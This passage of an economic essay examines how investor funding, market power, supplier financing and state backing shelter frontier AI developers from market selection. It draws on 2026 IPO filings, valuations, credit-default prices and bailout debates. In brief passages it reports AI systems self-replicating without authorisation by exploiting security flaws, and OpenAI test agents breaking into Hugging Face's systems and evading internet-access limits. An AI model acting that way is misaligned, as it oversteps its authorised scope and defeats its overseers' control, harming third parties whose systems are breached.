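Hendrycks points out that natural selection depends more on the number of generations than on the number of years, and he expects many generations of AI to fit into minutes. Companies turn over much more slowly. About a third of American concrete plants disappeared in the five years between censuses, and at that rate replacing half of them would take between eight and nine years. If each round of Rainey's bacterial experiment took that long, its 35 rounds would take about three centuries.

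Selection can work faster if the candidates differ widely and the replacements copy the best of them. In the simulated market with fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% although fewer than nineteen agents were replaced per run, less than one full turnover of the population. Part of that rise may have come from the rewriting itself. AI systems could also improve without relying on chance. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary says that evolvable AI will be able to pass on acquired traits and improve by design. Companies can also improve deliberately, as when a manager copies a rival's method, but that change comes from imitation, which is limited when firms are sheltered.

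When only a few companies compete, chance also affects which ones survive, and more time does not solve this problem. If five companies compete and the weakest is twice as likely to fail as each of the others, the first to fail will be one of the four better companies two times out of three. In the simulated market without money, nothing favoured any of the twenty founding lineages, yet on average fewer than seven remained after 25 rounds. In an industry with few companies, one may survive because of a well-timed funding round, and its way of using AI may spread merely because the company is still there.

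AI systems might eventually reproduce without a company's permission, and the number of companies would then matter less. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They add that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a reproducible test for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication. Such a test would examine the agents and the systems around them, and it would be needed even if a country had only one AI company and that company could never go bankrupt.

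## Whether market power and investor money shelter the leading AI companies

A frontier AI company can escape the threat of closure without government help. It may charge customers more than it costs to serve them and live on the difference, or investors may cover the shortfall when customers pay too little. Outsiders could only guess at both until October 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied to sell shares to the public and had to publish its accounts. Its closest rival, OpenAI, is still private, so most of OpenAI's figures come from press reports.

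### What entry costs and who collects the rent

Entering the market for frontier AI is expensive. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). From December it expects to owe about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to the filing as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). To match this spending, a newcomer would need tens of billions of dollars before it had many customers.

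Some newcomers can raise such sums. In early 2026 xAI was raising $20 billion, and in October the Chinese developer DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The two kinds of shelter, market power and investor money, therefore work against each other to some extent, because investors who tolerate losses also fund new rivals.

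Anthropic's margins have widened, which is consistent with market power. Computing cost it 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports about $5 billion in computing costs and $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, a ratio of roughly 30%. Most of this margin is not economic rent, since Anthropic also has to pay for staff, research and sales, and it still made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. At its full rate, the SpaceX contract alone will cost $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of third-quarter revenue.

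The owners of chips and data centres may be collecting much of the economic rent. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments as about $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $44.9 billion to Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. Google and SpaceX also sell models that compete with Claude. When computing is scarce, these suppliers can charge more, much as the union and the townships took a large share of what the Minnesota iron mines earned. Anthropic would then have less slack than its prices suggest.

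### How secure the leaders are

Three companies dominate sales of AI models to businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023, OpenAI had 50% and Anthropic 12%, so the ratio of Anthropic's share to OpenAI's rose about sixfold in two years, doubling roughly every nine months. In the replicator equation's worked example, with a selection strength of 0.5, doubling took seven years. Menlo has an interest in making Anthropic look good, but Anthropic's accounts also show revenue growing very fast, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

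The lead in quality is insecure too. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. OpenAI held the record in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it that November, and by September 2026 OpenAI had regained it with GPT-6 Astra. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead with 53 points on 7 September. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58.

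Customers also gain quickly from older advances. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI also found that year that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore probably not keep its excess profits for long, although anyone running an open model would still have to rent chips from the same few suppliers.

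Falling prices do not rule out rents, because costs have fallen too. Anthropic's computing costs shrank as a share of revenue even as the price of a given AI capability dropped. The strongest evidence that the leading companies are not sheltered from competition is that they still overtake one another.

Google and Meta are also sheltered because they can pay for AI from advertising profits. Such a company may lose customers over a weak model without being threatened itself, so competition now tests the whole business rather than its AI division. Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* quoted Citadel Securities analysts in November 2025 who thought that chief executives feared losing the AI race at least as much as overspending on it. An executive who thinks this way will keep funding a weak AI division for a long time.

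Even these profits have limits. *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that free cash flow was falling fast at the "hyperscalers", the largest operators of data centres. They now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from under 1% in 2024. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares in October. As these companies borrow more and sell more shares, their AI spending depends more on lenders and investors, who can refuse to fund it.

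Market power has thus done little to weaken the link between performance and growth, at least in sales to businesses. By widening margins, it may have let slightly weaker companies survive. Its clearest effect is to favour companies that can secure computing power. A small developer with a better training method but no chips would probably have to sell the method, or itself, to a larger one.

### Years of losses

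OpenAI was growing in the first half of 2025 but had an operating loss of $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion, the technology publication The Information reported that autumn. Revenue therefore covered about 36% of its operating costs. Anthropic's revenue covered 35% in the same period, and a café or a concrete plant with such results would close within months.

Neither company's losses prove that it has a soft budget constraint. An investor who buys shares in a loss-making company is betting on later profit. The investor sets a price and may lose the whole investment. The budget constraint becomes soft if managers can count on more money however badly the bet goes.

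Anthropic's later results support the idea of a bet. In the first half of 2026, revenue from customers covered 96% of its operating costs. The headline loss for that half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, which arose because investors held instruments convertible into shares and the shares had become more valuable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the filing that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors.

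OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion, which would be about the same as Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Press reports in August had said only that it was above $40 billion, so the later figure is uncertain. No comparable figure for OpenAI's 2026 losses is public.

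OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to spending far more than their revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Anthropic's agreements total as much as $807 billion over a decade, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express, though some are conditional and the final cost may be lower.

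Such contracts harden a company's budget constraint, because it owes the money whether or not customers buy its products. They also give its suppliers a reason to keep it in business. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover almost four years of operating costs at the early 2026 rate, even with no revenue. At $80 billion a year, roughly what its commitments imply, the money would last less than two years.

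### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some of the biggest investors in AI companies also sell them chips or computing power. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion and the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion. Economists call this circular financing because part of the investment returns to the investor as sales.

The IMF examined 14 such deals made since 2023 for its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that investors, mostly hyperscalers, put in about $300 billion of equity alongside $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. According to Stan, the companies receiving the investment owe about $320 billion of that debt. Even if they spent all the equity and their own borrowing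 on the promised purchases, they would cover only 44% of the total. The other $780 billion has to come from customers or later investors.

If AI companies' customers spend less than hoped, a supplier that has invested in those companies loses in several ways at once. Suppose a chip maker owns a stake worth 100 in an AI company, and the AI company has promised to pay 500 for chips that cost 200 to make. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses the stake and an expected profit of 300, and any loan it made may also go unpaid. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investment loses value when the sales tied to it disappear.

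Circular deals can also soften an AI company's budget constraint. Suppose a chip maker gives the company 100 in return for shares, and the company spends it all on chips that cost 40 to make. The chip maker's net cost is 40. If the shares turn out to be worth 60, the chip maker gains 20, whereas an ordinary investor who paid 100 would lose 40. A supplier may therefore fund a company that other investors would not.

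The supplier has this advantage only while it has chips to spare. If other buyers are queuing to pay 100 for those chips, giving them up costs the supplier the full 100. Suppliers thus have the strongest reason to prop up weak customers when demand falls, which is when competition should be weeding those customers out. But a supplier whose own sales are collapsing may not have the money to do so.

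Suppliers' support for AI companies is a private version of the soft budget constraint, and it also changes which companies succeed. A supplier gains more from an AI company that uses many chips than from one that gets the same results with few. The company that uses fewer chips may therefore attract less of the suppliers' money, even if its costs are lower.

The IMF has become more worried about these deals. In October 2025 its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that companies had paid for the AI boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not spread to the financial system, according to Realtid's *IMF*. In April 2026 the IMF mentioned circular financing but thought its effect on financial stability was modest. By October it considered a fall in AI-related shares and debt one of three main dangers to markets. In its scenario of a sharp drop in AI investment, world output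 is 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The IMF is also concerned by "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than companies have planned, according to the Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

### Bad news in the autumn of 2026

A company's budget is hard if investors give it less, or ask for more in return, when its prospects worsen. The autumn of 2026 was a test because investors became much more doubtful about AI within a few weeks.

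In September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, though *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) cites two investors who put the original target valuation at $1.5 trillion. By late October it had cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors resisted the price, according to a Financial Times report cited in Rai's *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (2026). It then lowered the amount it was seeking to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised $11 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the change to worries about spending on data centres and about new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections.

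The investors that these reports name for the November round do not include chip makers or the large cloud companies, which together had provided most of the money in February. A group from the United Arab Emirates was to lead the round, and OpenAI planned to raise part of the rest from wealthy individuals. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026), this hints that large institutions alone might not have provided enough.

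Investors did respond to bad news, but OpenAI hardly suffered. Its new valuation was still 47% above its March valuation of $852 billion. To raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, the existing owners give up about 1.6% of the company, compared with 1.4% at the higher valuation. Even if the valuation fell by three-quarters, they would give up only 6.4%. A company that can sell shares on such terms can cover large losses for a long time, so its survival depends less on its valuation than on whether investors will invest at all.

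Anthropic's valuation moved more sharply. Some investors cut their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, after the company told them its results. Revenue grew by just under 50% in the third quarter, after growing by about 140% in the second. In early November, as technology shares had their worst fall in more than a year, potential buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation*.

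Two weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, after planning to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and then slipped to around $99, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026). The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion from the public. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

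The public offering is better evidence than the private sale that investors were betting on Anthropic's prospects. Many of the people who bought shares in November had no earlier investment to rescue and no chips to sell to the company. They may still have been wrong about its prospects, as Blume and Easley's optimists can be. One analyst quoted in The Korea Times thought that some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company.

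Investors also sensibly shifted money towards the company with better published results. Anthropic had grown faster and nearly covered its operating costs, and it sold more shares than planned at a higher price, while OpenAI accepted less money at a lower price. In October, according to Rai, some investors were considering waiting to see how Anthropic priced its shares before committing more money to OpenAI. However, the two sales took place under different market conditions, and neither company was close to running out of cash. The sales therefore show how investors priced the companies, but not whether they would let one of them close.

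### What lenders charged

The debt market gives a clearer result, mostly for companies that build data centres for AI developers. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, borrows to buy chips and rents them out. Oracle, a much older software company, has borrowed heavily to build data centres. Lenders can insure against a borrower's default with a credit default swap, whose price rises as default looks more likely. The table gives the yearly price of insuring $100 of debt for five years. The October prices come from The Standard's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, which relays Reuters, and the November ones from a German report, *KI-Schulden* (2026). The last column assumes that lenders lose 60% of what they are owed when a borrower defaults.

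| Borrower | Mid-October 2026 | Late November 2026 | Implied yearly chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | – | $0.94 | 1.6% |
| Oracle | $2.88 | $3.56 | 5.9% |
| SoftBank (an investor in OpenAI) | $4.24 | $5.01 | 8.4% |
| CoreWeave | over $10 | $13.14 | 21.9% |

The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing risk, and few people trade these contracts. Even so, the differences are large. A year earlier, insurance on Oracle's debt cost $1.25, and its highest price during the 2008 financial crisis was $1.98, according to *Oracle's credit risk is spiking* (Jacobs, 2025).

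Lenders charged CoreWeave fourteen times as much as Alphabet. The gap would have been much smaller if they had been confident that somebody would rescue any large AI company. By contrast, economists found that when lenders thought banks were too big to fail, the banks' borrowing costs hardly reflected their individual risks.

Nvidia is a sponsor of sorts for CoreWeave. According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, it has invested in the company and agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. This lowers the exit threshold, but it does not cover CoreWeave's debts, which were about $47 billion at the end of September. Interest cost $846 million in the third quarter. *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*, another German report, notes that CoreWeave must repay $4.4 billion by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027.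 Shareholders were more hopeful than lenders. CoreWeave's shares rose by 22% on the Monday after Jensen Huang, who had recently left as head of Nvidia, returned to the job, but the cost of insuring its debt reached a record two days later.

The consultancy Gartner expects more than 80% of companies like CoreWeave to lose their independence by 2030. That would weed out many data-centre operators, but not necessarily the AI developers that rent from them. If a stronger company bought CoreWeave, the chips would probably keep running and customers such as OpenAI might notice little change. But if lenders refused to finance any new data centres, the developers would have to pay for more of them from their own reserves.

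Lenders have less influence over the developers themselves, which have raised money mainly through equity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNBC that the company would like to borrow in future and hoped for an investment-grade rating. The Paypers reports that rating agencies were likely to place it just below that. If Anthropic borrows heavily, it will face the kind of scrutiny from lenders that CoreWeave already faces.

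Investor money has therefore greatly lowered the exit threshold for frontier AI companies, since two of them survived years in which customers paid for little more than a third of their costs. It has not obviously weakened the link between performance and growth, because the faster-growing company got more money on better terms. Selection now partly favours what attracts investors and suppliers, such as a convincing story about the future and a large demand for chips. Some selection also happens among the investors, who compete with one another and can lose their money if they back the wrong company.

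### What the slack pays for

The companies use most of their slack to compete. Anthropic's largest expense is computing, and Mowshowitz reads its filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones. Some of this spending may turn out to be waste, if the IMF is right that AI needs less investment than companies expect. But this waste differs from Hicks's quiet life, because a manager who wanted an easy time would not sign contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars.

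A company with slack can also afford to be cautious. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got round the limits on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. According to Rai, Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because the company needed more time to work on safety.

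A company about to run out of money would have found these decisions much harder. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so shelving its successor cost it future sales but not current income. The company also acted out of self-interest, because it had just caused a public security breach and another could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Fear of these consequences is also a form of selection, and it favours safer behaviour.

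In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The old version promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The condition concerns a developer's lead, not its money. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, two weeks of computing cost about $0.8 billion, less than 1% of its cash, so it could afford to leave the machines idle. Falling behind would cost far more in a market where revenue can rise by more than $5 billion from one quarter to the next. Investors who give every leading developer more money don't change which one is ahead, so their money can't create the slack this policy requires. A lasting lead would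 create it, and so would an agreement among rivals to slow down together, the coordination Hendrycks hoped might restrain selection.

In practice Anthropic has been more willing to wait than the policy requires. It delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express, and in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and release for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". His promise goes further than both the February policy and the filing. In the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic commits itself to outside evaluators but will not slow down alone.

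The promise has not yet been tested against a rival that is pulling ahead. Shareholders will have little say if that happens. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes, and according to the filing, investors cannot force a takeover that is opposed by management or by the trust that elects most of the board. Management therefore does not face the threat of a hostile takeover, which may once have disciplined managers in other industries. The founders can use the company's slack to be more cautious or to race faster, and shareholders who object can only sell.

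## Whether state backing takes AI projects out of market selection

A state can support a loss-making AI company for much longer than investors and suppliers can, because it can tax and borrow. It may also have reasons to do so that are unrelated to profit. How far this takes the company out of market selection depends on the kind of support.

### What each kind of backing protects against

Suppose an AI company spends 20 a year more than its customers pay it. A rival then releases a better model, and the gap grows to 30. The table compares five kinds of state backing and ignores interest.

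| Backing | What the company gets | When the gap grows to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | 20 a year for work the state needs | It must find another 10, and the state may switch to the rival when the contract ends |
| Fixed subsidy | 20 a year | It must find another 10 |
| Equity stake | 60, once | The money lasts two years instead of three |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay its loans, up to 150 | It can borrow for five years instead of seven and a half |
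| Full ownership | Whatever the state decides to pay | The state pays 30 or closes it |

A contract or a fixed subsidy lets the company survive with a weaker model than before, but it still bears all the losses from falling further behind. An equity stake keeps the company running for a while, after which it has to convince another investor. A guarantee also keeps it running for a while, and lenders no longer need to judge how good the company is because the state will repay them if the company can't. If the state owns the company outright, only the government can close it.

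The terms of the backing can change this order. A state that buys new shares whenever a company runs out of money protects it as fully as an owner would. Some military contracts repay all of a supplier's costs plus a fee, which shelters the supplier more than a fixed subsidy does.

State contracts can also make a company stronger. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese facial-recognition firms that won contracts from local police later developed more software, including for commercial customers. The police bought the technology largely to control unrest, so commercial customers' preferences had little to do with which firms got this advantage.

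The US government's purchases from AI developers have been small relative to the developers' sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The maximum for one contract is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

### American stakes and offers

In August 2025 the American government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. Intel was losing money, and Asian competitors were taking its customers. The government had already awarded it the $8.9 billion under earlier programmes, much of it as grants that Intel would receive as it reached milestones in building factories. In the new deal the government dropped those milestones and paid $5.7 billion at once. Taxpayers gained shares but gave up payments tied to progress. Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US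 Government Stake in Nvidia?*, reports that President Trump estimates the government's gain at $60 billion to $70 billion. Even if Trump is right, the share price may partly reflect a belief that the government will keep helping Intel.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the government could "backstop" the borrowing that pays for AI chips and data centres. She withdrew the remark within hours. Altman said that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres and that the market should deal with the company if its investments went wrong. But The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* points out that OpenAI had also written to the White House asking for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American industry. Altman said the guarantees he had discussed were for chip factories. Those factories could also sell to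 OpenAI's rivals, so guaranteeing their loans would protect OpenAI less than guaranteeing its own debts.

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five leading developers and if one failed, others would take its place.

By then Altman had already raised the idea of giving the government shares. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*, reports in July 2026 put the proposed stake at 5%, and Altman suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund that would share the gains with citizens. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had held no such talks. In October Trump said of stakes in both companies, "I might. Maybe I could do that", but he ruled out nationalising them (Stan, 2026, *Trump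 says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. In June he introduced a bill for a public fund financed by a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. The government would get votes and board seats, and citizens would receive the returns.

Critics of these plans argue that a government would not let a company fail if it owned part of it. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) says this of the 5% stake. But owning 5% adds less financial reason for a rescue than it seems to. Suppose a failing company needs 60 to continue and would then be worth 40, so no private investor will pay. Its closure would cost the rest of the economy 30. A government that took over the whole company in return for the 60 would come out 10 ahead, whether or not it had already owned 5%. The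 US government did roughly this at General Motors, where it had held no shares and ended up with 61% of the new company.

A government stake matters more for its political effects. Officials who acquired the shares would look foolish if they became worthless, and citizens would notice if their payments from the fund shrank. Under Sanders's plan, the government would also share responsibility for the company's decisions. He nevertheless told the companies, "You won't be bailed out".

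A fund that owned shares in every leading developer would have less reason to rescue any one of them, since it would gain from the rivals that took the failed company's customers. But it would earn more if the companies competed less, and with 50% of the votes at each, it might be able to make them do so.

### Political favour without ownership

The government helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive, although it owned no part of the company. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his private life that raised concerns about national security. On 17 November the board said that it did not intend to take him back. Six days later it reinstated him. According to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), the board said that people at "senior levels" of government had helped satisfy it that his return posed no security risk. Trump told CNBC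 that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them". Huang denies that Trump pressured the board.

This episode shows that a manager's job can depend partly on his standing with the president. It was not a rescue of the company, because Nvidia was in no danger of closing. Shareholders also wanted Huang back. The shares rose by more than 30% on the day, and Trump said that their earlier fall had made the directors easier to persuade. Nobody can tell what the board would have done without Trump.

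Huang's political ties had helped Nvidia before. In 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling a chip designed for China, then reversed the decision within days of Huang's meeting with Trump, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. From January 2026, a licensing rule gave the government a share of the proceeds from such sales.

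Trump has since considered taking a stake in Nvidia. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, objected that the company does not need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). A stake would do little to help Nvidia survive while it is so profitable, but it could make the government more lenient towards Nvidia's customers. As a shareholder, the government would profit when AI developers bought more chips, so it would have the same reason a supplier has to keep weak developers in business.

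Political disfavour has done less damage than these cases might suggest. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court. Its revenue still grew by about 140% in the second quarter. Political ties therefore influence selection in the American AI industry, but so far customers matter far more to whether a developer survives.

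### Promises not to rescue

On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a resolution against rescuing AI companies, or financial institutions that had lent to or invested in them. Failing firms would go through bankruptcy, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). The resolution, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, would have Congress refuse such firms "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" and help the people harmed instead. It also rules out emergency lending and large payoffs for departing executives.

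Senator Adam Schiff followed on 19 November, writing that "No AI company is too big to fail" (Schiff, 2026). He planned to introduce a Senate resolution after the Thanksgiving recess but had apparently not done so by early December, and the House does not seem to have voted on its version. Both would lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Their sponsors could then try again with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

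Such a resolution would not be binding even if both chambers passed it. Lenders have reason to doubt it, because refusing a rescue is much harder during a crisis than before one. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down a $700 billion rescue for the financial system. Share prices plunged, and the House passed an amended version four days later. Unlike the resolutions, the Dodd-Frank ban on rescuing individual financial firms had the force of law. Berndt and colleagues found that lenders thought the rescue of a large bank less likely after the 2008 crisis than before it, but still did not rule one out.

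Dodd-Frank also gave regulators another way to deal with a failing bank. An AI company has only ordinary bankruptcy, and would need a loan to pay for chips and salaries while a court sorted out its debts. If one developer failed in a healthy market, a rival would probably buy its models and hire its staff. Sacks's promise is believable in that case, but much less so if investors lose faith in AI altogether, since the likely buyers would all be short of money at once.

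The resolutions may still have some effect. A politician who has voted for one would find a rescue more embarrassing, and the promised help for workers addresses one of the main reasons governments save large employers.

A ban on rescuing insolvent firms would not stop help that arrives before a company is in trouble, such as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill that the Senate approved in November. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call the bill a covert bailout and object that it would write many of the industry's preferred energy policies into law and speed up the building of data centres. By Block's definition it is not clearly a bailout, because it helps sound companies as well as distressed ones, but it might still lower the exit threshold. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also criticise a White House request of 12 November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity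 incidents.

### Rescue or backlash

A government might also have to decide whether to rescue an AI developer after an accident rather than a financial crash. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether frontier AI is too big to fail in this sense. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurers could make developers more careful.

Trout's argument requires that AI be able to cause a disaster large enough to force an emergency response, and that the government consider the industry too important to lose. He thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. The second seems increasingly true to him because administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to the economy and national security. Developers who expect the state to cover part of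 the damage have less reason to prevent it.

The state can bear the cost of damage a company causes without bailing the company out. It may pay for the emergency response, compensate victims, or offer cheap loans and contracts afterwards. Trout briefly examined the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010 and suggested that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on government emergency services at first.

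Trout also reasons that the more likely an AI disaster is to bring a regulatory backlash, the less likely it is to bring a bailout. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the public and regulators turned against nuclear power. Its growth slowed in the United States, and Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for years.

The Fukushima accident suggests that a government can rescue a company while restricting its industry. In 2012, while most of Japan's reactors stood idle, the government put ¥1 trillion into the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, and took control of it. The company supplied electricity to the capital and owed the accident's victims enormous compensation, so closing it would have hurt both its customers and the victims. An AI developer whose models ran inside hospitals and banks might be in a similar position. Its shareholders could lose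 nearly everything while the government kept its systems running and restricted the rest of the industry.

A backlash would not restore selection for carefulness either, because it would hit careful developers as well as careless ones. American nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by inspecting one another. Their shared insurer requires them to belong to the inspection body and considers its findings when setting premiums, so careless plants pay more for insurance.

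Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose replacing the unspoken promise of rescue with a limited, explicit one. They cite the American law on nuclear accidents, under which private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage, nuclear operators together cover roughly the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest. The government could require AI developers to pay premiums and meet security requirements in return for a similar promise. If it set the premiums according to risk, developers would be charged for protection they now get free, but Trout notes that the government has usually struggled to set premiums this way.

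### State investors in China, the Gulf and Europe

China spends public money on AI mostly through investment funds. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in January 2025, and several city governments bought stakes in the developer Zhipu AI that year.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Wenwei Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) finds that government funds chose firms that looked weaker than those private funds chose, but that these firms then grew faster. Private investors also tended to follow the government into the same firms, so part of the growth may come from the money that state investment attracts rather than from the government funds' good judgement.

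China has let some recipients of state backing fail. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip maker with local government backing and plans to spend 128 billion yuan, ran out of money in 2020 and closed without having made chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked chip group, defaulted on its bonds the same year. A court reorganised it, and new investors, some of them state-backed, took over. Its main chip businesses carried on, so the threat of failure applied to the owners but mostly not to the factories and their routines.

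Market selection has also been severe among Chinese AI developers. By early 2025 the start-up 01.AI had given up training the largest models. A hedge fund had financed the growth of DeepSeek, which became the best known of these developers that January.

The Gulf states mainly buy minority stakes in foreign companies. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which the state investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of its OpenAI stake is not public. In the autumn of 2026, funds from the United Arab Emirates discussed investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $10 billion would buy about 0.8% of the company.

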